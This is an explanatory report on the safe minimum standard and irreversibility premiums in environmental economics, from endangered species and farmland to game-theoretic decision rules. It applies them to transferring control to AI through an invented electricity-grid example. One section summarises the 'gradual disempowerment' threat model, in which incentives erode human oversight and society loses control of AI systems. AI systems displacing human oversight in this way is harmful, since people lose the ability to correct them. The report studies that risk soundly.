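# Safe minimum standards as an alternative to computing an irreversibility premium, from endangered species to human control of AI

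## What is the choice between a fixed standard and a computed premium?

Some choices cannot be undone, and nobody can reliably estimate the odds of their possible outcomes. A dam may kill the last population of a fish species, or a city may build over the only site where a rare plant grows. Environmental economists have argued since the 1950s about how a government should decide in such cases, and they have developed two methods.

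The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard, the older of the two approaches, in 1952, and Richard Bishop restated it in 1978. Under this standard, society keeps a resource above the level at which its loss could become irreversible, unless the social cost of doing so is intolerably high. The alternative is to compute an irreversibility premium, the amount by which the expected gains from an irreversible choice must exceed its expected losses to justify making it now. The decision-maker estimates the possible gains and losses, their probabilities, and the value of the lost freedom to choose later, and goes ahead only if the expected net gain is at least as large as that value.

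Bishop and Scott recount in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* that Ciriacy-Wantrup thought first of plants and animals, though he also applied his rule to farmland and water quality. The same problem now comes up when people hand decisions over to AI systems, which may also be hard to undo. Whether either method applies to AI depends a good deal on what "irreversible" means, which is less obvious than it looks.

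### Irreversible choices

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working. He can't get those hours back, but losses like that don't need a special rule. In practice, irreversibility depends on whether people can get back to roughly where they were, and on how much money and effort that takes. Someone who paints a kitchen the wrong colour can repaint it, but someone who knocks down a three-hundred-year-old house can only replace it with a different one.

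Whether a choice can be reversed affects how much harm a mistake can do. If it can, the harm is roughly what people suffer before they notice the mistake, plus what it takes to correct it, so trial and error is sensible. The harm from an irreversible mistake has no such limit, and later generations may continue to suffer it.

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm may mean lost flexibility, where a step taken today removes choices that somebody will want later. Or they may mean the loss of something distinctive, such as a species, that neither money nor a substitute can really replace. He finds that climate change best fits the first idea and extinction the second. Only lost flexibility leads him to an "irreversibility premium", a willingness to spend more on precautions. (The same premium can be described as the extra benefit an irreversible choice must offer to be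 justified.) He thinks the loss of something distinctive suggests a way of thinking about the problem but no particular method.

Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that a government that clears an old forest for farming may be able to grow a new one that looks much the same, although its ecology will differ. Other losses are physically reversible, but only at a cost nobody would reasonably pay. Ciriacy-Wantrup's definition of the standard already allowed for this economic irreversibility. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) similarly counts a decision as irreversible if its expected cost of reversal is large, whether that cost is physical, legal, financial or political. Economic irreversibility is probably the kind that matters most for AI, since people can nearly always switch a computer off but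 may no longer have the means to run things without it.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and nescience

Ignorance about the future also comes in degrees. The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserves "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

Two friends who toss a coin to settle who pays for lunch face a risk. They know both outcomes and the odds of each.

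A couple buying a house next to an empty field don't know whether the council will let a developer build on it. They can describe both outcomes well enough, but they have no sound basis for putting the chance of building at 20% rather than 70%, a situation economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Bishop and Scott added nescience, a state in which even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Someone who throws away a box of old papers from a dead parent's attic is in this position, because a lawyer, a historian or a grandchild might one day want something in it for a reason nobody has thought of. Bishop and Scott's own examples include penicillin, which came from a mould, and Taxol, a drug from the Pacific yew. They argue that nobody could have expected either discovery even shortly before it happened, so a list of reasons to protect yew trees made then would have left out one of the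 best reasons.

Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not turn Knightian uncertainty into risk, because the probabilities then depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Bishop and Scott show this with the example of a dam that would cool a river. A fish downstream cannot spawn if the water falls below a certain temperature, and engineers cannot tell whether it will. The dam would also shift sediment, which might create new spawning grounds in warmer water further down. If an analyst lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, each gets a probability of one half. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because it finds the new grounds. If the analyst lists these separately, the probability of extinction drops to one third. Nescience makes the problem worse, because the probabilities of the listed outcomes should add up to one minus the probability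 of a surprise, which nobody knows.

Most economists still use probabilities. Bishop and Scott, who favour the safe minimum standard, admit that their mainstream colleagues mostly ignore it. Those colleagues would use the best available estimates, add a premium for keeping options open, and see no need for a separate rule.

### Why an open choice is worth something

The premium is usually based on the value of being able to use later information. Suppose a government could clear a forest for farmland. It has a fair idea of what the crops would earn but knows much less about what the forest is worth, perhaps because scientists are only about to start testing its plants for medicines. If the government clears the land now, the results will come too late to matter. If it waits, it can clear the forest if the plants turn out to have no medical use and keep it if they do. Waiting gives up a few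 harvests, but it lets the government avoid clearing the forest when it would have regretted doing so.

Economists call the expected gain from being able to use the later information quasi-option value. The OECD traces the idea to 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. It resembles a financial option. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land with gold under it, although mining it now would lose money. The investor gains the right to mine the gold if the cost of extraction falls, without any obligation to mine it.

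Even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, and not about the spread of possible results, should give up something to wait. This is because a forest left standing can still be turned into a field later, but the old forest can't be brought back once it is cleared.

The premium does depend on learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the option to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting each have value only because of the other. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if no amount of study can remove the ignorance. It thinks the approach still works when probabilities are unknown, since waiting may reveal them. That seems a fair answer for Knightian uncertainty, but it is weaker for nescience, because nobody can estimate the value of information about possibilities that nobody has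 identified.

Keeping a choice open sometimes requires taking action and spending money. A government that postpones cuts in greenhouse gases remains free to spend the money on something else, but the gases build up in the meantime, and some of the warming may be permanent. Cutting emissions and postponing the cuts can therefore both cause irreversible losses.

Some writers on AI also use this reasoning, sometimes too broadly. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, concludes from it that systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. That is true of a system that compares only "act now" with "never act". The OECD's forest calculation also maximises expected value, but it favours waiting because waiting is one of the options it compares.

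### Transferring control to AI

Transfer of control means giving AI systems decisions that people used to make, to a degree that may be hard to take back. It differs from a single irreversible act by an AI system, such as shutting down a power station at the wrong moment, because it determines who makes such decisions from then on. The transfer can also be partial. Shu and Wei distinguish a system that only advises, one that sets a process in motion, and one that commits an organisation with no real chance of reversal. They argue that pressure to cut costs and delays moves organisations along that scale until the people who are supposed to review the system's decisions do so only in name.

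*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that society as a whole could lose control this way without any AI system seizing power. The paper starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but this need for human participation is much of the reason institutions serve people, and it goes unnoticed because no society has ever been without it.

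Suppose AI systems then become better and cheaper at one task after another. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind rivals that do not, so it relaxes its oversight or shrinks. Long before automation is complete, people expect it and stop training for the jobs it will take, and employers stop paying for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens, as some governments that rely on oil revenue do now. Losses of human control in one area spread to others, for example when companies use their new wealth to lobby against limits on AI.

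Each of these steps can look sensible to whoever takes it, but the means of correcting a mistake weaken along the way. Strikes lose their force if firms can do without workers, and protests lose much of their force if the state can do without people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe the end state as effectively irreversible, even though no single step has to be. They think people can still intervene, and they list the location of the tipping points as an open research question.

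The argument is a chain of plausible incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how far along it any country has gone. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that all the feedback in the argument makes matters worse, whereas in real societies people also notice what is happening, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated something like this and replied that pressure in one part of society undermines resistance in the others. Their reply explains how opposition could fail but hardly shows that it will.

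Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable. It is less reassuring about any particular organisation, because a company forced by public outcry to put people back in charge may no longer have anyone who knows how to do the job. He also expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks rather than a calm return to the old order, and if he is right, the odds are harder to estimate than they would be for a steady drift.

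### The grid operator

This report uses one invented example throughout. An operator runs a country's electricity grid from a control room, where engineers work in shifts around the clock. They match supply to demand, decide which lines to take out of service for repair, and restore power after a blackout. An AI system has advised them for some years. It has become very good, and the managers are now considering letting it run the grid by itself and closing the control room.

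The two parts of the proposal differ in how easily the operator could reverse them. If the AI system runs the grid while trained engineers stay on shift, the operator can return to human control on the day something looks wrong. Once the room closes, the engineers retire or find other work, and nobody trains their successors. This loss is economically rather than physically irreversible. The operator could still rebuild the room, but that might take years, and in the meantime the grid would depend on the system that the operator had stopped trusting.

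The room could also disappear without anyone deciding to close it. The operator might first drop the night shift, since little happens at night, and then the trainee programme, since trainees would have no careers to look forward to. A few years later, the remaining engineers might approve whatever appears on the screen because they are too out of practice to do anything else.

The operator faces all three kinds of ignorance. Transformer failure is a matter of risk, because the operator has decades of records on how often it happens. A storm worse than any the AI system has met is a matter of Knightian uncertainty, because the operator can imagine the system coping or failing but has no sound probability for either. The system may also fail in ways no engineer has thought of. The operator would learn something about the last two kinds from each year the system ran the grid with engineers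 standing by. Keeping the engineers there would cost their wages and training, plus whatever the grid loses when they step in needlessly.

An operator that follows a safe minimum standard would first determine how many trained people and how much working equipment it needs to run the grid without the AI system, then keep them unless the cost proved intolerable. An operator that computes a premium would need to estimate the probability that the system fails badly after the control room has closed, but it has no record of such failures to base the estimate on.

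## What did Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop propose?

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup grew up in Germany and taught agricultural economics at the University of California from 1938. In *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, Vaughn (1997) traces his ideas partly to German farm management, which treated care of the soil as essential to running a farm well. He set out the safe minimum standard in *Resource Conservation* (1952), which even economists sometimes found hard to read. He had already explained the idea more plainly in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951), a booklet for farmers.

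Ciriacy-Wantrup defined conservation as moving the use of a resource towards the future, and depletion as moving it towards the present. A rancher who reseeds a worn-out pasture is conserving it, even if cattle still graze there. He told farmers that conservation can be wasteful, because past some point the extra grass costs more than it is worth. He was content for people to weigh costs against returns in most decisions, but the safe minimum standard added a floor for cases in which a mistake might be permanent.

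### The critical zone

The floor applies only to resources that renew themselves but can be depleted beyond recovery. It does not cover oil and metal ores, which do not renew themselves, so any use leaves less for later. It also does not cover sunlight, which arrives whatever people do. Soils, forests, groundwater and wild species renew themselves, but how people use them now affects how much there will be later. Some of these recover only if people act in time. Nobody can bring back the passenger pigeon, for instance, because no breeding birds are left.

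Ciriacy-Wantrup used the term "critical zone" for the range of depletion within which further loss may become uneconomical or impossible to reverse. The zone takes a different form for each resource. If farmers pump too much water from an underground basin, the ground may compact or salt water may seep in. Gullies can quickly make a field too expensive to farm. A pasture may stay green while overgrazing and repeated fires replace its best plants with poorer ones.

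Most of these losses are economic rather than biological. Seidl and Tisdell (2000) stress this difference in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, their close reading of the 1952 book. A loss can become economically irreversible before it becomes biologically irreversible, and the point at which this happens can change. Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that it depends on technology, what people want and social institutions. For example, some American farmers had abandoned land because restoring it cost too much, then ploughed it again when crop prices rose.

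Seidl and Tisdell illustrate the idea with a graph. The horizontal axis shows how much of the resource remains, and a curve shows the cost of reversing its depletion. To the left of the economic threshold, reversal costs more than it is worth. Further left is the biological threshold, beyond which no amount of money can reverse the depletion. The critical zone is a band just to the right of the economic threshold, and the standard keeps the resource to the right of that band.

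The band is there because nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. The cost of reversal is uncertain and probably depends on how quickly and how fully people want the resource back. Seidl and Tisdell complain that several later writers ignored the band and assumed that an analyst could calculate the threshold and go right up to it. That would remove the safety margin, which was the reason for having a standard.

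The same graph applies to the grid operator's engineers. If the operator has forty engineers and loses two, it can hire two more and have the others train them. If it has only three left, they may be unable to both cover the shifts and train newcomers. The managers can't tell whether this problem starts at fifteen engineers or at eight, so a cautious operator would keep more than fifteen.

### Practices and conditions

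Ciriacy-Wantrup thought it impractical to define the standard for most resources as a single quantity, such as a maximum harvest per year, because physical conditions vary so much from place to place. He suggested that governments instead specify either the conditions people must maintain or the practices they must follow. A rule about conditions might forbid gullies, limit the bacteria in a river, or require ranchers to leave a set weight of forage per acre at the end of the grazing season. A rule about practices might require farmers to plough along the contours of a hill, or loggers to leave a certain number of seed trees standing.

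He accepted simple limits where they worked, such as a cap on the water pumped from a basin each season. But a mixed farm has no equivalent figure. An official would have to add up its wheat, milk and apples in calories or some other common unit, and could learn little about the soil from the total.

Seidl and Tisdell cite research that found a similar preference in communities that share a fishery or a pasture. These communities tend to regulate how, where and when members may harvest, and less often how much, partly because such rules suit what a community can control.

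Following a practice does not guarantee the result. A farmer can plough along the contours and still lose soil. The 1952 book therefore requires evidence that a practice keeps the resource out of the critical zone. It also requires evidence that no other practice would do so at a lower total social cost. If terraces and permanent grass would both prevent gullies, the government should choose whichever costs society less. It need not calculate whether preventing the gullies is worthwhile, because the standard already requires it.

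Above the floor, ordinary economics applies. Ciriacy-Wantrup doubted that anyone could find the most profitable way to use a country's soil or forests. He expected policy to improve through trial and error, which is reasonably safe well above the critical zone.

### Why he expected the cost to be small

Ciriacy-Wantrup admitted that some of the effort to meet the standard would later prove unnecessary, and he counted this waste as the standard's cost. He expected the cost to be moderate because many landowners already met the standard without being told to. Farmers in northern and central Europe, for example, kept their soil far above the danger point because doing so was profitable.

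In *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor* (1972), his student Richard Bishop later separated three claims within this argument. The first is that the costs are small in absolute terms if people act early and choose the right methods. The second is that they are small compared with the losses they prevent, and the third is that they are small compared with what countries spend on national defence and public health.

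The claim about early action is the most useful, because people can check it case by case. It is also plausible, since a bird that is still common may need little more than undisturbed land, while the last few dozen survivors may need guards, research and artificial feeding. The comparison with the losses prevented is harder to check, because the argument for the standard starts from the premise that those losses are hard to measure. The comparison with defence shows only that a country could afford the standard, not that the money would be well spent.

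Bishop added that the argument assumes people are causing the decline. If a species is dying out naturally, saving it could cost a great deal. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the costs are still generally small. In the 1950s most conservation problems were local, and it was fair to assume that most land use already met the standard. Environmental damage has since become more widespread, so meeting the same standard may now require much larger sacrifices.

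### The comparison with insurance

Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the cost of the standard to an insurance premium. He applied the comparison to California's farmland in *The "New" Competition for Land and Some Implications for Public Policy* (1964). Towns were spreading over the irrigated valleys, which held the state's best soil. In the Santa Clara Valley, south of San Francisco, all the urban growth since 1947 would have fitted into 26 square miles, but developers had scattered it so widely that each of the valley's 200 square miles had at least one housing development. Unlike a farmer's switch from pasture to orchard, building a suburb over an orchard was unlikely to be reversed.

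In this case the premium was the extra cost of building on the foothills and on poor soils. Savings on flood control, drainage and sewage would offset some or perhaps all of that cost. The possible loss was the income from irrigated farming and everything that depended on it. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought reliable long-term figures for either the premium or the loss would be hard to produce, so he compared their orders of magnitude and concluded that the premium was worth paying.

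His conclusion depended on having enough water for both farms and cities. Without it, he thought the gradual loss of farmland would be a sensible adjustment, and the state should focus on keeping it orderly. So although the rule does not require probabilities, somebody still has to judge whether the resource is likely to have a useful future.

The comparison with insurance is a little loose. A fire insurer sets its price from records of earlier fires and pays the owner after the house burns down. The safe minimum standard provides no compensation after a loss. It is more like paying extra for a brick house because wood burns more easily. The buyer can find out the price of the bricks without knowing the probability of a fire.

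This insurance premium also differs from an irreversibility premium. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by building in the valley rather than on the foothills, but would permanently destroy farmland with an expected value of $7 million. Ciriacy-Wantrup's insurance premium is the $10 million that society gives up by building on the foothills, which an analyst can calculate from construction costs alone. The irreversibility premium is the value of keeping the choice open, and calculating it requires probabilities. The analyst then compares it with the valley site's net advantage of $3 million. The developer should not build in the valley yet if the premium is $5 million, but can go ahead if it is only $2 million.

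### Bishop's exception

In his 1952 book, Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that society should realise the standard "under all conditions". Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, instead called for avoiding extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large", and treated how large is unacceptable as a question of fairness between generations. Most later writers have included this intolerable-cost exception in the rule.

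Bishop had explained his reasons a year earlier in *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977). Ciriacy-Wantrup had linked the standard to a strategy from game theory that minimises the largest possible loss. Ready and Bishop (1991) abandoned this defence. Taken literally, the strategy would require society to spend $299,999,999 to avoid a possible loss of $300 million, however unlikely the loss. Bishop observed that neither people nor governments behave like this. A homeowner will usually buy fire insurance if it is cheap, but may accept the risk if it is very expensive.

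The change may be smaller than it looks. Bishop credited the insurance reasoning to Ciriacy-Wantrup, and people consider the price when they buy insurance. In the farmland paper, he checked that the premium was modest before recommending it. Bishop and Scott also note that Ciriacy-Wantrup called the standard "an objective" of conservation policy, so other objectives could take priority. If he was right that the costs are nearly always small, an exception for very large ones would seldom apply.

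Still, it matters that Bishop wrote the exception down. Under the original wording, a government that let a species die out had failed to meet the standard, whereas under Bishop's it might have met it. People who want to build the dam therefore have a reason to argue that saving the fish costs too much, and somebody has to decide how much is too much. Bishop left that decision to society. He thought economists should estimate the cost and help people put it in perspective.

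### Who has to prove what

The rule also shifts the burden of proof. An ordinary benefit-cost analysis justifies saving a species only if the measured benefits of saving it are at least as large as the benefits of the project that threatens it. The species' defenders therefore have to put a value on it, and anything they cannot measure is likely to count for nothing. Under the safe minimum standard, society preserves the species unless someone shows that doing so costs too much.

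Seidl and Tisdell describe the burden slightly differently, saying that whoever might damage the environment has to show that the activity is harmless. The two versions are compatible, because a developer could argue either that the project will not push the species into the critical zone or that giving it up would be intolerably expensive. At the grid operator, the managers who wanted to close the control room would have to justify doing so, rather than the engineers having to prove that the AI system was going to fail.

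A common objection is that nobody can prove an activity completely harmless, so the rule would stop almost every activity. Seidl and Tisdell reply that the burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof. A law can make the developer produce the evidence without demanding certainty. This answers the objection, but the rule's effect then depends largely on how much evidence the law requires. If the law accepts a consultant's brief assurance, moving the burden will make little difference.

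### The California condor

Bishop applied the approach to the California condor, a large vulture. When he wrote in 1972, about 60 condors were known to survive. They nested mainly in a national forest north-west of Los Angeles and fed on dead animals, mostly from the cattle ranches around the San Joaquin Valley. Oil drilling and mining threatened to disturb the nests, and housing and crops were replacing the grazing land.

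Bishop could list benefits of saving the condor. People enjoyed seeing condors or reading about them, and some who would never see one were willing to pay to keep them alive. But he saw no way to determine what condors would be worth to later generations, so he set out to estimate only the cost of protecting them.

He measured the cost of leaving the habitat alone as the extra cost of producing the same amount of oil and minerals elsewhere, rather than their full value, because people would still get the goods. Suppose a company could supply phosphate from the condor's habitat for $5 million, and a mine elsewhere could deliver the same amount to the same customers for $7 million. Protecting the condor would then cost $2 million.

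This shortcut works only if the habitat would supply too little phosphate to affect its price. If opening the habitat would make phosphate cheaper, the method would leave out the gain to consumers, although it would also overstate the gain to producers. Bishop thought both errors would be minor here because the habitat could add so little to total supplies.

He also warned against counting too much as a cost of protecting the condor. Limits on building in the hills also protected water supplies, scenery and outdoor recreation. The whole cost of a dam that irrigates fields and prevents floods should not be charged to irrigation, and the same reasoning applies to land-use rules. He would count only the changes that the government had to make to those rules for the condor.

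The 1972 paper gave no total because the work was unfinished. In the 1977 paper, Bishop put the benefits lost by not developing the habitat at about $3 million a year, mostly from oil. He thought this was probably too high because he had calculated it with a constant oil price of about $10 a barrel. If the price rose, oil left in the ground would become more valuable, and drillers could still extract it later if society changed its mind. Bishop estimated that $3 million was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

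The chewing-gum comparison makes the cost of saving the condor look trivial, but it would do the same for almost any single species. Another economist had already asked what it would cost to save all the others. Bishop answered that the condor was unusual because it lived above possible oil fields, and that most threatened species should cost much less to save. His answer is reasonable, but he was making a prediction about species he had not studied.

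Ciriacy-Wantrup had said that costs would be small for those who acted early, but it was already late for the condor, with only about 50 birds left by 1977. Bishop conceded that the species might already be past recovery, since nothing done so far seemed to have stabilised its numbers. The $3 million therefore bought only a chance of saving it.

Bishop used the same case to compare his rule with a more cautious form of benefit-cost analysis developed by the economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher. Both methods begin by subtracting the measurable benefits of preservation from the net benefits of development. Bishop supposed, for illustration, that this left $1 million a year in favour of drilling. Krutilla and Fisher would then ask whether the benefits nobody could measure, including quasi-option value, might be worth at least another $1 million a year. If so, they would favour preserving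 the condor. Bishop would ask whether $1 million a year was more than the present generation was willing to give up to spare later generations the risk.

Bishop noted that in practice the two methods could lead to much the same advice. But under Krutilla and Fisher's method, the analyst has to judge how large the unmeasured benefits might be, and Bishop doubted that anyone could do so more than a decade or two ahead. Under his own method, the public has to say how much it is prepared to sacrifice.

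### The missing institutions

Seidl and Tisdell argue that later writers kept the rule but dropped much of the thinking behind it. Ciriacy-Wantrup believed that any study of conservation should begin with institutions, by which he meant arrangements such as property rights, taxes, credit and custom. These help determine how people use a resource and what it costs to protect it.

His booklet for farmers gives several examples. An annual property tax taxes the land's expected future profits every year until the farmer earns them, so it encourages farmers to take their profits early and wear out the soil. Banks often based loans to western ranchers on the number of cattle. If a rancher wanted to sell some of the herd to rest an overgrazed pasture, the bank might object, even though the remaining animals would be healthier. If the bank changed its policy, protecting the pasture would cost the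 rancher less.

An analyst who takes the tax and the bank's policy as given may therefore conclude that the standard is too expensive, even though changing either would have made it affordable. Seidl and Tisdell find this narrower approach in several papers from the 1990s that treat the standard as a supplement to benefit-cost analysis, or as a warning that a decision needs a closer look. They think Bishop's exception encouraged this approach, because "unacceptably large" costs sound like something an economist should calculate.

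The charge seems fair to those later papers but less so to Bishop, who said explicitly that economists could not settle the matter. His condor study also examined how land-use policy would have to change, but it did not go as far as Ciriacy-Wantrup, who wanted to know which institutions would keep a standard in place once people adopted it.

In the farmland paper, Ciriacy-Wantrup found that zoning had failed to do this. The farmers whose land it protected usually wanted to repeal it once developers offered them enough money. He proposed that the state buy the right to develop the land and hold it permanently. Farmers could keep farming and would no longer pay tax on their land's value as building plots, but they could not sell it for housing when prices rose.

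## What justifies preserving first when probabilities are unknown?

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop first defended the safe minimum standard with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what another player does. In a game against nature, society chooses an action without knowing which of several states of the world is true or how likely each one is. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules for playing such games. Bishop relied on minimax loss, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss.

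In *Endangered Species, Irreversibilities, and Uncertainty*, Smith and Krutilla (1979) commented on Bishop's 1978 article, and Bishop replied. By 1991 he had abandoned the game-theoretic defence because it could support either side.

### Two games

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, described two equally plausible games that lead to opposite choices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that saving a plant costs society 10, in any unit, and that a disease costs it 100 if nobody can cure it.

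In the insurance game, doctors already know that the plant contains a cure, but the disease may never come. The table gives society's losses.

| Society's choice | Disease never comes | Disease comes |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 10 | 10 |
| Develop the land | 0 | 100 |

A society that preserves the plant loses 10 whatever happens, while one that develops the land might lose 100. Minimax loss therefore favours preservation.

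In the lottery game, the disease is certain, and nobody knows whether the plant contains a cure.

| Society's choice | Plant contains no cure | Plant contains a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 110 | 10 |
| Develop the land | 100 | 100 |

If society saves the plant but finds no cure, it pays for both the plant and the disease, a total of 110. If it develops the land, it loses 100 for certain. Minimax loss now favours development, and would do so even if saving the plant cost only a penny, because the worst result of preserving would still be a penny worse than the disease alone. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the standard, although they still found the standard intuitively appealing.

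The grid operator faces something like the insurance game if its engineers could certainly take over from a failed AI system, and something closer to the lottery game if they might be unable to.

The lottery game's table is the insurance game's table with 100 added to both numbers in the first column. The extra 100 applies whichever option society chooses, so it seems to give no reason to choose differently. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this bonus invariance, the principle that a bonus or penalty that comes with a state of the world, whatever people do, should not change their choice.

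Minimax loss violates the principle. Someone whose garden will lose £100 worth of plants if tomorrow stays dry has just as much reason as before to carry an umbrella in case it rains. Under minimax loss she would leave it at home, because her worst outcome now comes on a dry day, when an umbrella is only a nuisance.

The numbers in the table are supposed to measure how bad each result is. A defender of minimax loss might argue that a society already suffering from an incurable disease would find it harder to pay the extra 10. If so, and the extra cost hurts twice as much in a crisis, the table should show 120 instead of 110.

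### Minimax regret

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argued that Bishop had given up on game theory too early. He attributed the problem to the minimax loss rule, which violates bonus invariance and ignores how much worse a wrong choice is than the right one. He preferred minimax regret.

Regret here means the difference between what society loses and what it would have lost had it made the best choice for the state of the world that turned out to be true. If a traveller buys insurance and nothing goes wrong, the regret is the price of the policy. If the traveller goes uninsured and breaks a leg, the regret is the hospital bill minus the price of the policy. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

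In the insurance game, a society that preserves the plant regrets spending 10 if the disease never comes. If it develops the land and the disease comes, it loses 100 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 90. The figures are the same in the lottery game, where saving a plant that contains no cure wastes 10, and destroying one that contains a cure leaves society 90 worse off than saving it would have.

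| Society's choice | Largest regret, insurance game | Largest regret, lottery game |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 10 | 10 |
| Develop the land | 90 | 90 |

Minimax regret therefore favours preservation in both games. In general, if preservation costs C and the disease costs L, the maximum regret is C for preserving and L − C for developing. Preserving has the smaller maximum regret whenever C is less than half of L.

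Palmini treated the two games as parts of one larger game. This is sensible because people rarely know either that a disease is coming or that a particular plant will cure it. If both are uncertain, there are three states to consider.

| Society's choice | No disease | Disease, and the plant cures it | Disease, and the plant does not cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 10 | 10 | 110 |
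| Develop the land | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax loss favours development here, because 100 is less than 110. The largest regrets are still 10 and 90, so minimax regret favours preservation.

Palmini concluded that developers must make the case for going ahead, and that the standard is not absolute because it depends on how much society gives up by not developing. That fits Bishop's intolerable-cost exception well. In his example of a possible loss of $300 million, minimax regret would require society to spend at most $150 million, rather than almost the whole sum.

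That is still a lot of money if the loss is very unlikely, and the limit stays at $150 million whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. With only two states, minimax regret gives the same limit as assuming even odds, but the two methods give different limits when the analyst lists more states. In the three-state table, someone who gave each state a probability of one third would preserve the plant only if that cost less than a third of L. The regret limit stays at half of L, because it depends on the largest regret and not on how many states share it.

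### An extra option

One weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options comes out best. Suppose, in the insurance game, a developer also proposes a much larger scheme. It would bring in 85 if the disease never came, but it would destroy other medicinal plants too, so society would lose 300 if the disease did come.

| Society's choice | Loss if no disease | Loss if disease | Largest regret |
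|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| Develop the land | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Build the larger scheme | −85 | 300 | 290 |

Society rejects the larger scheme because its maximum regret is by far the highest. But having the scheme as an option raises the maximum regret of saving the plant from 10 to 95, because if the disease never comes, a society that saved the plant has missed a gain of 85 as well as spending 10. The ordinary development therefore becomes the recommended choice.

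This problem is practical as well as mathematical, because a developer who wanted the ordinary project could propose an extravagant one to make the ordinary one look better. Officials could refuse to consider such proposals, but they would need some other basis for deciding which ones were serious.

Still, an added option affects the regrets only if it would have been the best choice in at least one state, so a proposal that is worse than an existing one in every state makes no difference. *Maximin Safety* (2015) proposes a related rule, in which people stay as far as possible from the worst outcome, and it lets even a plainly inferior option affect the decision. The paper uses this to explain the "decoy effect", in which adding such an option changes what people choose among the others. The rule is therefore a plausible account of how people shop, but that gives governments little reason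 to follow it.

### Rules based on the best and worst outcomes

Minimax loss makes most sense against an opponent, such as a chess player looking for the most damaging reply. No opponent chooses the state of nature, so always planning for the worst state may be far too pessimistic. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the usual complaint that the choice depends entirely on the worst state, however bad that state is. They found that Milnor's axioms do not always require this. If some states are worse than all the others whatever people do, people can ignore those states without breaking the axioms.

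According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. Someone who puts all the weight on the worst outcome is using minimax loss, while a more hopeful person puts some weight on the best outcome.

Putting a 20% weight on the best outcome is enough to change the result of the lottery game. Preserving then has a weighted loss of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 110 = 90, less than the certain loss of 100 from developing. Preserving has the lower loss in the lottery game whenever the weight on the best outcome is above 10%, and in the insurance game whenever it is below 90%. So anyone who is neither very pessimistic nor very optimistic would preserve the plant in both games.

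Hurwicz later reached a more general result with Kenneth Arrow. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1972) asked how a rational person could choose with no reason to think any state more likely than another. They required that choices stay consistent as options are added or removed, that renaming the states or listing the same state twice make no difference, and that an option never rank below another that is no better in any state. They showed that choices meeting these requirements can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes.

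This is surprising, because one would expect the outcomes in between to count for something. A small example shows why they do not.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A and B each have the same result in state 1 as in state 2, so those states count as one. A then loses 100 in one state and B loses 100 in the other, and since neither state is more likely, A and B tie. B and C both lose 100 in state 2. B also loses 100 in state 1, and C also loses 100 in state 3, so they tie as well. If both ties hold, A also ties with C, even though C is worse than A in state 2 and better in no state.

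Most people would prefer A to C, but Arrow and Hurwicz's requirements rule out that preference. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) notes a similar problem with Hurwicz's own axioms, which contradict one another if someone strengthens the dominance requirement in a natural way.

Arrow and Hurwicz's result allows caution but gives no reason for it. Bishop and Scott use the result to argue that minimax loss is not irrationally cautious, since it meets Arrow and Hurwicz's requirements for rational choice. But they admit that the opposite rule, choosing the option with the best possible outcome, also meets those requirements.

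It also creates a problem for the standard in the game where both the disease and the cure are uncertain. Preserving loses 10 at best and 110 at worst, while developing loses 0 at best and 100 at worst. Developing is better on both counts, so no rule based only on best and worst outcomes can prefer preservation, however pessimistic the person using it. Such a rule ignores the state in which the disease comes and the plant cures it, which is the reason for saving the plant.

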